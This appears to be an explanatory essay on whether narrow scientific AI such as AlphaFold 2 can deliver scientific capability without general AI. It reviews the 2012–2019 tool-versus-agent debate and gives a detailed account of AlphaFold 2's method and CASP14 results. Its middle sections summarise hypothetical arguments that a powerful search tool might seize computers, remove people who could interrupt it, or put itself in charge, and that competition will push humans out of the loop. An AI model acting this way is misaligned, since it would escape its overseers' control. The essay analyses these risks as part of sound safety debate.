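# AlphaFold, weather models and materials discovery systems: can scientific capability be had without general AI?

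## What it would mean to separate scientific capability from general AI

AlphaFold 2 is a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, released it in 2021. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the program was far more accurate than its competitors on a problem that had been open for more than fifty years. AlphaFold 2 cannot read a sentence, plan an experiment or explain why a protein takes the shape it does.

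Several other systems are lopsided in the same way. Between 2018 and 2023, specialised programs for forecasting the weather and for finding faster algorithms also reached or passed the best existing methods in their fields, and others led to large, disputed claims about new materials. None of them used human language. Meanwhile, the AI industry as a whole was moving the other way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a clear trend from single-task systems towards flexible generalists. Whether scientists need general systems or can get most of what they want from specialised ones matters for policy as well as for research.

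### Narrow systems, general-purpose models and agents

A narrow system is an AI system trained for one family of tasks, such as predicting protein structures. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from broad data, mostly text and code, and people use it for many unrelated tasks. Agency means choosing and carrying out a series of actions towards a goal, rather than answering one fixed kind of query. A capability is unbundled if users can have it without the others that usually accompany it in general-purpose models, such as language, planning and broad knowledge.

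The border between narrow and general is less firm than these definitions suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as AI for one specific task or a few very similar ones. It then lists AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt models of this type to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind, and design ring-shaped protein fragments. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay on AI policy, gives AlphaFold as an example of narrow AI. The disagreement is mostly about how wide a "task" is. All these jobs concern the shapes and contacts of molecules, so a definition by family of tasks would classify AlphaFold 3 as narrow. That classification seems more useful for asking whether scientific capability can be separated from general AI, because adapting AlphaFold 3 to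 a new class of molecule does not give it language or the ability to plan.

Agency is separate from generality. Bengio and colleagues list image generators as general-purpose, yet an image generator only returns a picture. A chess program chooses a long series of moves to try to win, but it is narrow, since it only plays chess. A system's lack of language therefore does not settle whether it has agency, and one has to check for both.

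People who worry about AI risk care about this separation because the dangers they rank highest, above all systems that act outside anyone's control, grow with planning, broad knowledge and independent action, all of which a protein predictor lacks. If scientific tools can be built without general AI, society could speed up work on the tools while developing general AI slowly.

That reasoning applies an older idea, differential technological development, which means speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. In their preprint *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues credit the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set it out in his book *Superintelligence*. They use climate policy as their model, because it moved low-emission technologies ahead of dirtier ones. In the peer-reviewed version, retitled *Risk-sensitive innovation*,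 Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) propose delaying or halting technologies that raise a risk and favouring those that lower it, namely defences against the risky technology, improvements to its safety, and substitutes for it. The policy works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change the order in which technologies arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

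In this scheme, a narrow scientific system would be a substitute for general AI, as solar power is for coal. The comparison is imperfect because solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, whereas a protein predictor does only a small part of what a general-purpose model might do for biology.

### Three claims that people run together

When someone points to AlphaFold as proof that science does not need general AI, the remark may contain any of three claims.

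- Operation: the finished system works without language or agency.
- Origin: its developers could have built it without progress in general AI.
- Reach: the same path is open to other sciences.

The claim about operation is the easiest to check, by looking at what goes into the system, what comes out, and whether anything in between depends on a language model.

The claim about origin concerns a history that did not happen, so it can only be tested indirectly, by looking at where the methods came from, who paid for the work and whose computers it used. The claim matters because, if each narrow system grows out of general AI research, a restriction that slows that research would also slow the development of the tools that were supposed to replace general AI.

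How much of science specialised AI systems could cover is a forecast, and it depends on how many sciences have suitable problems. *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), a DeepMind essay, says that the company's science team looks for problems with an enormous number of possible solutions, plenty of data and a clear measure of success. For example, a protein of 400 amino acids has 20^400 possible sequences, because there are 20 kinds to choose from at each position. *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?* (Richardson, 2026) gives a similar description, drawn from a study of AlphaFold 2's influence, and adds that the problem should be a bottleneck for its field. Although DeepMind has every reason to be optimistic, its essay concedes that data are chronically lacking on most of the natural and social world, including the soil, the deep ocean and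 the informal economy. Some problems that suit AI in principle may therefore have to wait until the data exist.

Narrow systems may also be limited in the kind of result they can give. *The new AI for science is different*, an essay by a climate scientist, contrasts networks that output an answer directly with language models that output a method for finding one. The networks resemble trained intuition. A forecasting network, for example, takes a weather map and produces the next one without giving reasons. A language model can return an equation or a procedure that people can check and perhaps learn from. Some narrow systems also search for algorithms, so the division is not clean. But if scientists in a field mainly want explanations, a very accurate predictor may not give them the capability they need.

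### What the systems are made of

To judge the claim about origin, we need some idea of how developers make these systems. Nearly all of them are neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of simple calculations. Training sets those calculations. The network makes a prediction for an example, and a program measures the error and adjusts the network slightly to reduce it. For a weather network, each example is a pair of weather maps, often six hours apart.

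Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large network has billions of them. Researchers measure the work of training, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, so adding up a bill of twenty items takes nineteen. FLOP count the total work, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. The total matters here because compute costs money. According to Bengio and colleagues, building a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, including computing, data and skilled staff.

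Inductive bias is knowledge of a problem that designers build into a network's structure so that the network need not learn it from data. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the standard example from image recognition, where a convolutional network applies the same small detector everywhere in a picture, so it does not have to learn what a cat looks like in each corner separately. For proteins, the corresponding knowledge is geometric. Rotating a protein does not change its shape, and the distances between any three of its parts must fit together as the sides of a triangle. Jumper and colleagues built both facts into AlphaFold and credit this approach with making it learn far more efficiently from limited data. Such knowledge comes from the science being modelled, so it is the ingredient that depends least on general AI.

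Graph neural networks have a built-in bias about which things affect which. They represent entities as points (nodes) and relationships as links (edges), and pass information along the links in rounds. If the staff of every railway station phoned the neighbouring stations with all the news they had of delays, each station would have news from one stop away after one round of calls and from three stops away after three. This scheme suits atoms in a crystal and places on a weather grid. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) treats such constraints on how entities interact as a general design principle.

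In a transformer, by contrast, every element of the input can draw on every other from the start, and training determines how much it does so. A reader of the recipe "beat the eggs with the sugar, then fold them into the flour" looks back to the eggs and sugar to understand "them", and pays little attention to "with". The network does something similar in numbers. For element *i* it computes

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j,$$

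where *v_j* is the information that element *j* offers and the weight *a_ij*, which depends on the content of both, sets how much of it element *i* takes. The weights for each element add up to one. This operation is known as attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for machine translation, and most leading general-purpose models now use it.

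Diffusion models generate new examples that resemble their training data. During training, a program adds increasing amounts of random noise to real examples, and the network learns to remove it. To generate a new example, the trained network starts with pure noise and removes it step by step until the result looks realistic. Different starting noise leads to a different result, which is useful when a question has several reasonable answers, such as what next week's weather will be.

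Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt but no correct answers, much as a beginner at darts can improve without a coach by seeing where each throw lands. In science, the score often comes from a simulation or an automatic scorer, a program that grades proposed solutions without human judgement. Griffin and colleagues describe a project with the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne in which a network learned to control the shape of the plasma in a simulated fusion reactor.

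Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another model, or on its own earlier outputs. The trained model can pick up much of the teacher's skill faster than it would from raw data, but it also picks up some of the teacher's mistakes. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) used the technique to compress a group of networks into one that needed less computation to run. The teacher need not be a general-purpose model. For example, AlphaProteo, DeepMind's system for designing proteins, learned from experimental structures and more than 100 million structures that AlphaFold 2 predicted.

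AlphaFold 2 operates without general AI, but its development drew on research into language. It takes protein sequences and known structures as input, outputs a set of coordinates, and doesn't process human language. But it relies on attention, and Jumper and colleagues acknowledge that success in language processing inspired the use of attention on protein sequences. Part of its training, in which the network fills in hidden amino acids, copies the method of BERT, a language model that learned by filling in hidden words. Training took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips.

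The seriousness of this failure depends on what "general AI" covers. If it includes research on language, AlphaFold 2 clearly borrowed from it. If it means only general-purpose models, AlphaFold 2 used none, and the original transformer was a translation system, fairly narrow by today's standards. A borrowed part may also be replaceable. Jumper and colleagues found that one component of the network could use either attention or an operation that needs less computation and still produce highly accurate structures, though using both worked better. The rest of the network still used attention, so this result weakens the case for dependence but doesn't refute it.

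### What "superhuman" can mean

Writers on AI often call AlphaFold superhuman, and the word can refer to three different comparisons.

One comparison implied by the word "superhuman" is with human experts. The Google DeepMind safety paper applies the word to AlphaFold because it predicts structures more accurately than the most capable scientists. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a table of AI levels in which "superhuman" means outperforming 100% of humans, and lists AlphaFold at that level with the chess program Stockfish. Human performance is a sensible benchmark for chess because people play it. Hardly any biologist works out a protein's structure by looking at its sequence, so outperforming biologists at this task tells us less. The same table lists calculator software under "No AI", although a calculator also outperforms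 everyone at arithmetic. "Superhuman" doesn't imply breadth either. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "superintelligence" for superhuman ability across virtually all domains, which rules AlphaFold out.

A harder comparison is with the best earlier software, because that is what scientists would otherwise use. Weather forecasters have for decades relied on physics simulations run on large computers. Griffin and colleagues report that DeepMind's 2023 weather system outperformed these traditional models in accuracy and speed. AlphaFold also beat other programs in 2020, in a blind contest to predict unpublished protein structures.

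The last comparison, with experiment, is the easiest to misread. If the score measures how far a prediction is from the experimental result, the best possible score is exact agreement with the experiment. Jumper and colleagues accordingly claim only accuracy "competitive with experimental structures in a majority of cases". Predictions can be much cheaper and faster than measurements. By Griffin and colleagues' figures, determining one structure by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000, while AlphaFold needs minutes to hours on a graphics chip. A prediction could also be more accurate than a particular measurement, but only a better measurement would show this. Richardson still expects researchers to validate predicted structures in the laboratory, and Griffin and colleagues think simulations will more often guide physical experiments than replace them.

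A system can succeed by one of the three measures without succeeding by another. For example, a materials model might match quantum-mechanical calculations more closely than any earlier software before anyone has made any of the substances it proposes.

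## The early argument over tools and agents, 2012–2019

The idea that people could have the benefits of AI without building agents is older than the scientific systems now cited as support for it. Between 2012 and 2019, a small group of writers, most of them worried about machines far more intelligent than people, argued over whether such a machine could only answer questions and let humans do the acting. Their usual examples were route planners and chess programs.

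### Karnofsky's tool AI

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend donations to the institute, a small organization that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute's researchers assumed that a superintelligent machine would have a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, and would act to maximize that score. They wanted to find a safe function, but Karnofsky objected that the machine need not act at all.

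His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it. He generalised this into two steps. Both tools and agents begin by finding the action that would make some quantity *P* as large as possible, given a fixed data set *D*. In symbols, they look for

$$A^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[P \mid a, D],$$

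the action *a* with the highest expected value of *P*. An agent then carries out *A\**. A tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. If more data would help, the tool reports what to collect and why, and people decide whether to collect it.

The argument runs as follows:

1. In nearly all existing software, finding the best action and carrying it out are separate steps.
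2. Programmers can therefore leave out the code that carries it out.
3. A program without that code is not maximising anything in the world, so there is no reason to expect it to deceive its users.
4. So a very capable AI could run as a tool, and it would be extraordinarily useful and much safer than an agent.

Karnofsky was not highly confident that intelligence always divides into these steps, but he thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default.

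A tool in this sense need not be narrow. Karnofsky had in mind a general intelligence that could advise on anything, whereas AlphaFold 2 is a narrow tool. He also argued that specialised programs were outdoing people in more and more fields, and that they might change the world so much before general AI arrived that safety theories from 2012 would be useless.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) replied on behalf of the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that tool AI was much harder to build safely than it sounded, and that most of the difficulty lay in the step that tools and agents share. He did not claim that tool AI was impossible, or even a bad idea.

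Karnofsky had described a tool as a program that scores every possible action and reports the best. Even Google Maps does not check every route, and for harder problems a complete check is hopeless. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube as an example. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They did it by studying the puzzle's structure and inventing a new method. A planner that outperforms people on hard problems would also have to do original research and write its own code. If that is right, a tool searching for an answer would already have much of what makes an agent hard to predict.

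Displaying the answer is difficult too. IBM's chess program, Deep Blue, chose its moves by searching billions of possible lines of play, and nobody could read through them to learn why it preferred one. Yudkowsky's scientific example was a planner that recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer. People could not confirm by reasoning that the protein would fold as predicted, but they could spend the time and money to make it and check. An opaque answer in biology is therefore less worrying than an opaque plan for reforming an economy, which nobody can test in a laboratory first.

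Requiring that users understand the answer creates new problems, because a program that chooses its reports partly by their effect on the reader may select a harmful report that scores well. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program accurately predicts that the patient will soon die, the patient reads this and commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost.

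Karnofsky replied in the comments with a proposal about AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. If someone could compute a good approximation of AIXI's best policy, he argued, a fixed procedure could print that policy in readable form, and people could question it, adjust the program and act only when satisfied. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts its own future inputs by combining a huge number of programs, and that nobody knows which parts of those programs represent atoms, people or anything else, so a simple printing procedure would have nothing readable to print. This objection seems serious for a general tool but weak for a narrow one, because a narrow tool's designers choose its output format. AlphaFold 2, for example, returns coordinates, which biologists know how to read.

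The two men also disagreed about ordinary software. Karnofsky thought that most of it makes suggestions. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval, and that trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. He thought programmers keep a person involved mainly where the person can still do something the software can't. His case against tools as the default therefore depends on how the drawbacks of human advice compare with its benefits, and both can differ greatly from one science to another.

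### Bostrom on tools, oracles and search

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discussed tools alongside three other designs. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign pursues broad goals without waiting for instructions. He defined a tool as a system that its designers did not intend to be goal-directed. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he accepted that superhuman oracles, such as calculators, already exist in narrow fields. But he thought that anyone able to build a good general oracle could probably build a generally capable AI.

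Bostrom made two arguments that bear on science. One is that a modern economy contains an enormous variety of tasks, and writing special-purpose software for each would take so long that some tasks would change and others would appear before the work was finished. Software that can learn new tasks by itself would therefore have a great advantage, and it would need general intelligence. The weak point of this argument is its assumption that people will keep writing each program more or less by hand.

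Bostrom's argument about search begins with a programmer who specifies only what counts as success and leaves the software to find a solution. Hard problems need clever search, and a sufficiently clever search may include planning the search itself, such as where to look first and how to use the available computers. A plan that scores well may start by acquiring more computers and removing anyone who might interrupt. He concluded that the safety of a powerful tool may be an illusion, and that designers might do better to build an agent openly, so that they can at least see its goals. *Tools want to become agents* (2014), a short blog post, raises a similar worry more directly. If someone asks a planning tool how best to use the resources at hand, the tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to put it in charge.

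How much this matters for a scientific program depends on what the program searches through. A search over chess moves can only return chess moves, so it can't return a plan to buy computers. A search over all computer programs, or over free-form plans in English, has no such limit.

### Gwern's two arguments for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen made the most thorough case against relying on tools (Gwern, 2016). He accepted Bostrom's worries about search but put most weight on two other claims, that agents will be worth more money than tools and that they will be more intelligent. One of his examples of a tool was a network that learns from chemical structures labelled as useful or useless drugs and then classifies new ones, while doctors run the trials.

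According to the economic argument, users want a task done rather than advice on how to do it. As the software gets faster and more accurate, the person who approves its output becomes the slowest step and eventually a source of mistakes, so competition favors whoever removes that person. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trader who causes half the delay in a trading system limits it to twice its present speed, however good the algorithm becomes. Human involvement became a source of mistakes in chess, where strong players with computers at first chose most of the moves themselves, later picked among the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 increasingly lost games through their own errors. Gwern concluded that users will prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse,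 although law and the fear of disasters may delay the change.

The same formula can weaken his argument when applied to laboratory work. If growing and testing a protein takes two weeks and choosing the next one takes a scientist an afternoon, an agent that chooses instantly saves almost no time. To help much, it would have to choose much better proteins or also run the equipment.

His more original argument is that an AI that chooses what to learn from can learn more from less data. Suppose a chemist wants to know, to within one degree, at what temperature between 0 and 1,024 °C a compound breaks down. Testing a list of temperatures drawn up beforehand takes about a thousand tests, but choosing each temperature after seeing the last result takes only ten, because every test halves the remaining range. In general, if *ε* is the acceptable error as a share of the range, choosing this way makes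 the number of tests grow with log(1/*ε*) instead of 1/*ε*. Gwern presents this as a toy problem and gives larger cases as well. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by imitating human games and became superhuman only when it played against itself and met positions that no human game contained. A robot arm that moved at random would almost never grip anything, so a record of its movements would contain almost no successes to learn from.

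Gwern extended the point from data to every choice made while a network is built or used, including which parts of the input to focus on, how long to compute, how fast to learn and what structure the network should have. He also gave a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and so behave as a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and enough time to benefit from exploration. He conceded that agents are harder to build, may need much more computation to train, and sometimes learn less from each example.

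In the learning argument, Gwern defines actions too broadly, including even the attention inside a transformer. By that standard AlphaFold 2 has considerable agency, yet it only answers one fixed kind of query and does nothing afterwards. Developers can also use an agent to choose the training data or design the network, and then release a product that is only a tool. Most of Gwern's evidence therefore shows that agency helps in making a system, not that the product itself should be an agent. The exceptions are the examples in which the system must keep gathering data while in use, as in a series of experiments.

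Gwern also doubted Karnofsky's claim that Google Maps was a tool. Its directions change the traffic that it then measures, and he assumed that Google constantly tests changes on its users to increase usage. The software alone may be a tool, but together with the company and the drivers it behaves more like an agent.

### Drexler's services and Ngo's objections

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 talk at a conference in London, Eric Drexler argued that people had formed their picture of advanced AI when real AI was rudimentary, so they had extrapolated from human minds. By 2018, there were enough working systems to look at instead. His long 2019 report of the same name proposed a model called comprehensive AI services (CAIS).

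A service in this model is a system that performs a bounded task with limited time and computing. Translation is one service and protein design could be another. Drexler treated general intelligence as a property of a collection of services that people can combine and extend. His premises were that developers build AI systems for particular tasks, that they can automate more and more of this development, and that services can themselves develop new services. The collection could therefore come to cover nearly everything people want done without anyone building a single agent that does it all. This answers Bostrom's point about the number of tasks, since nobody would have to write each program by hand.

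Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) illustrates the idea with Google Translate and AlphaGo. They are different programs, and nobody has a reason to write one program that both translates and plays Go. The review adds that services would be safer than general-purpose agents because they would not need the human-like goals and desires that an agent needs to operate independently. In a later addition to his essay, Gwern lists Drexler's report as the opposing case, in which narrow tools win economically despite the benefits of agency.

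Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler, raised objections in 2019. He argued that many complex tasks don't split into parts that separate services could handle. To write his own critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how to divide that work between one service that understands and another that writes. He also thought that a system that learns its own internal divisions would outperform one whose parts have roles fixed by people, since networks trained as a whole were already outperforming hand-designed pipelines. Drexler's model relies on fixed, known roles for its safety. The disagreement is therefore about how much performance developers lose by keeping the parts separate, which experiments can measure.

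### Predictions for scientific AI

None of these writers made detailed forecasts about protein structures or the weather, and most were thinking of machines far more capable than any scientific system. Their arguments about superintelligence may therefore hold even if a prediction drawn from them fails for a scientific system. Still, each argument has an implication for science that later events can support or contradict.

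| Argument | Prediction for scientific AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools as the default (Karnofsky) | The most useful systems return answers and leave the decisions to scientists | Agents make major discoveries that scientists with tools could not |
| Unverifiable answers (Yudkowsky) | Scientists cannot check the answers of strong tools by reasoning, and must test or trust them | Strong tools return reasons that experts can follow and verify |
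| Too many tasks (Bostrom) | Specialised systems cover a few areas, and developers then turn to software that learns new tasks by itself | Specialised systems keep spreading to new sciences at reasonable cost |
| Powerful search (Bostrom) | Programs that search freely for solutions satisfy the stated criterion in ways their designers did not intend | Such programs return solutions that hold up as their designers meant |
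| People as the slow step (Gwern) | Developers wrap tools in agents as soon as that pays, first where human decisions cause most of the delay | Scientists keep operating tools by hand even where this holds up the work |
| Choosing what to learn from (Gwern) | Systems that pick their own data or experiments overtake those that learn from fixed data sets | The leading systems go on learning from fixed data sets |
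| Bounded services (Drexler) | Separate systems cover science one task at a time, and people combine them for larger jobs | One general system replaces many specialised ones |
| Indivisible tasks (Ngo) | A system trained as a whole beats a chain of specialised systems on work that does not divide neatly | Chains of specialised systems do as well or better |

Some of these predictions are compatible even though their authors disagreed. If a laboratory lets an agent operate a protein predictor, that supports Gwern's economic argument without contradicting Drexler, because the predictor is still a bounded service and his model allows agents among the services. It would count against Drexler's model if the agent no longer needed the predictor and could work out the structures itself.

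## AlphaFold and the protein structure contests, 2018–2021

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a compact shape inside the cell. The chain is often several hundred residues long. Because a protein's shape largely determines what it does, people who design drugs or study enzymes want to know the position of every atom. Reading a protein's sequence is now cheap, but working out its shape in the laboratory is slow and expensive. Jumper and colleagues report that about 100,000 different proteins had known structures, compared with billions of known sequences. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that even in human proteins, decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the residues.

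Structure prediction means computing a protein's final shape from its amino acid sequence. This is a smaller problem than explaining how the chain folds, since a program could get the shape right without following any of the folding steps.

Structural biologists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive built up over about fifty years. The philosopher Daria Zakharova writes in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that it held roughly 170,000 structures in 2020, many of them for proteins already in the archive. Griffin and colleagues put the cost of one X-ray structure at about $100,000, and at that rate replacing the whole archive would cost about $17 billion. Most contributors wanted to understand a particular protein and were not thinking of training a neural network.

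### The CASP contests

Since 1994, research groups have tested their structure prediction programs in CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures other laboratories are still determining or have just determined but not made public. Entrants submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results. Entrants cannot tune their programs to unpublished answers, so CASP gives much better evidence of a program's accuracy than a test on old structures.

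The usual CASP score, the global distance test (GDT), runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one, calculate the share of residues that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, and average the four shares. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. If 60% of residues are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 82.5. Researchers treat a prediction that scores above 90 as roughly as good as an experimental result.

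According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, the accuracy of protein structure prediction improved slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016. The gains were mainly on moderately difficult proteins, and the hardest ones still could not be predicted accurately. The large gains came in 2018 and 2020.

### Clues from evolution

One approach to the problem is to simulate the physical forces between atoms. Jumper and colleagues note that this needs far too much computation for even moderate-sized proteins, and that the models of the forces are not accurate enough. The other approach uses evolution. Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein, and the differences contain hints about which residues touch.

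Suppose four species have these versions of a protein fragment seven amino acids long, where each letter is an amino acid. Lining up related sequences this way gives a multiple sequence alignment.

| Species | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | G | K | L | A | S | E | V |
| B | G | K | L | A | T | E | V |
| C | G | E | L | A | S | K | V |
| D | G | E | L | A | T | K | V |

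K (lysine) carries a positive charge and E (glutamic acid) a negative one. Wherever position 2 has K, position 6 has E, and vice versa, probably because the two residues touch in the folded protein. If a mutation gave both the same charge, they would repel each other and damage the protein, unless a second mutation restored the opposite charges. Position 5 also varies, but independently of position 2.

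Mutual information measures the difference. For positions *i* and *j* it is

$$I(i,j)=\sum_{a,b} p_{ij}(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p_{ij}(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)},$$

where *p_i(a)* is the share of sequences with amino acid *a* at position *i*, and *p_ij(a,b)* the share with *a* at *i* and *b* at *j*. For positions 2 and 6, the pairs KE and EK each occur in half of the sequences, twice as often as chance would predict, so the result is 2 × ½ × log₂ 2 = 1 bit. For positions 2 and 5, all four combinations occur exactly as often as chance predicts, and the result is zero.

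Four sequences are weak evidence of contact. Species A and B may share a K and an E only because they inherited both from a recent ancestor. If residue 2 touches 6 and 6 touches 9, then residues 2 and 9 may vary together without touching. Prediction programs therefore need many sequences and a way to separate direct contacts from these other patterns.

AlphaFold 1, DeepMind's entry for the 2018 contest (CASP13), used a neural network to do this. Senior, Nelson and colleagues (2020) trained the network to predict the distance between every pair of residues. These distances give more information about a structure than a list of pairs that touch. A separate optimisation procedure then searched for a shape that fitted the distances. AlphaFold 1 was the most accurate program in the contest. Jumper and colleagues describe networks of this kind as borrowing from computer vision, because they turn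 a grid of evolutionary correlations into a grid of distances, much as a vision network turns one picture into another.

### AlphaFold 2, step by step

DeepMind replaced this program with a completely different one for the 2020 contest, CASP14. AlphaFold 2 is a single network that predicts atomic coordinates from sequences, so training can use errors in the final shape to adjust every earlier stage.

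AlphaFold 2 starts by using standard bioinformatics tools to search several sequence databases for relatives of the protein. One of these, the Big Fantastic Database, covers 2.2 billion sequences. The network receives an alignment of the sequences found, along with the known structures of a few similar proteins (templates) if there are any. It stores its working information in two grids, where each entry is a list of numbers. The alignment grid has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue. The pair grid has an entry for every pair of residues, so a protein with 300 residues has 90,000 entries.

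Both grids then pass through 48 blocks of a design that Jumper and colleagues call the Evoformer. Within a block, attention operates on the alignment grid, both along each sequence and down each column. The pair grid adjusts the attention along the sequences, so that two residues with a strong connection in the pair grid draw more on each other. Information also flows the other way:

$$z_{ij} \leftarrow z_{ij} + W\Big(\sum_s a_{si}\otimes b_{sj}\Big).$$

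Here *z_ij* is the pair entry for residues *i* and *j*, *s* runs over the sequences, and *a* and *b* are short lists of numbers that the network derives from the alignment grid. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. Training sets the weights *W*. If one number stood for "lysine here" and another for "glutamic acid here", the sum for positions 2 and 6 of the toy alignment would count how often the two occur together. The network can compute something like the mutual information above, but it learns which patterns to count during training.

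The pair grid also has to describe something that can exist in three dimensions. The distances among any three residues must satisfy

$$|d_{ik}-d_{kj}| \le d_{ij} \le d_{ik}+d_{kj}.$$

If residues 10 and 50 are 5 Å apart and residues 50 and 90 are 6 Å apart, then 10 and 90 cannot be more than 11 Å apart. One operation in the Evoformer, the triangle multiplicative update, therefore revises each pair using the two other sides of every triangle that contains it. Leaving out some scaling steps, it is

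$$z_{ij} \leftarrow z_{ij} + W\sum_k u_{ik}\odot v_{jk},$$

where *u* and *v* come from the pair grid and ⊙ multiplies matching numbers. Triangle attention does a similar job with attention weights. Neither operation forces the distances to obey the inequality. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who reviewed the paper before publication, thought this one of its best ideas. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, a 2021 blog post, he observed that many groups, including his own, had been trying to impose such rules mathematically. AlphaFold 2 only makes it easy for entries that ought to agree to influence one another.

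After the Evoformer comes the structure module, which produces the shape. It treats each residue as a small rigid body with its own position and orientation. All of them start at the same point, facing the same way, and eight rounds of adjustment move them into place. In each round the residues exchange information through invariant point attention. Every residue *i* generates a few points *q* and *k* in its own local coordinates, and a transformation *T_i* places these points in the space that all residues share. The attention between residues *i* and *j* then includes the term

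$$-\gamma\sum_p \lVert T_i q_i^p - T_j k_j^p\rVert^2,$$

which reduces the attention when their points lie far apart. If someone moved and turned the whole protein by a transformation *R*, every *T_i* would become *RT_i*. Since *R* does not change any distance, the attention would stay the same. The network therefore does not have to learn that a protein lying on its side is the same protein.

During these rounds the module ignores the bonds that hold the chain together, so every part of the protein can move at once. A penalty late in training trains the network to keep the bonds intact, and a conventional physics program then removes any remaining impossible bonds and atom collisions. This last step does not make the structure more accurate, so physics simulation contributes almost nothing to the prediction.

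To train the network, Jumper and colleagues needed a measure of error that didn't depend on how the two structures were laid on top of each other. Their main measure looks at the structure from each residue in turn:

$$L = \frac{1}{N_{\text{frames}}N_{\text{atoms}}}\sum_{k,i}\min\big(c,\ \lVert T_k^{-1}x_i - \hat{T}_k^{-1}\hat{x}_i\rVert\big).$$

For each residue *k*, the formula aligns the predicted position and orientation with the true ones (marked with a hat) and measures how far every atom *i* is from where it should be. The cap *c* stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the result. This measure also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image, which comparing distances between atoms cannot do, because those distances are the same in both. Training adds several smaller goals, including filling in hidden residues, as in BERT, and estimating the network's own error at every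 residue.

The program then sends its output back through the network up to three more times, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. To see how the predicted structure develops, they trained a separate structure module for each of the network's 48 blocks, which gave 192 intermediate structures over four passes. LmrP, a bacterial protein, had the right shape after the first few blocks. ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, went through several wrong arrangements and needed nearly the full depth of the network.

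The last ingredient is self-distillation. Jumper and colleagues trained one version on the PDB, used it to predict the structures of about 356,000 sequences with no known structure, and kept the confident predictions. They then trained the same network again from scratch, drawing three-quarters of the examples from these predictions and a quarter from the PDB. The new network could learn from the predictions because it had to reproduce them with less information, using cropped proteins and thinned-out alignments.

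Training took eleven days. About a week of that was spent on some ten million examples, each a stretch of 256 residues, and the rest on longer stretches. This was a modest amount of computing for a company like Google. AlQuraishi had expected to find that DeepMind had overcome the hard parts with sheer computing power, but he concluded that its software engineering had made such power unnecessary. The engineering impressed him, and he thought universities would find it harder to copy than the hardware.

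### The result at CASP14

In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 predicted the protein backbone with a median error of 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best group. Jumper and colleagues calculated these figures by superimposing the predicted and real structures and measuring the error at one central carbon atom per residue, leaving out the worst 5% of residues. For all atoms, including the side chains that stick out from the backbone, AlphaFold 2's error was 1.5 Å and the next best group's was 3.5 Å. *Where to From Here?* reports that AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on the GDT scale for about 70% of the targets.

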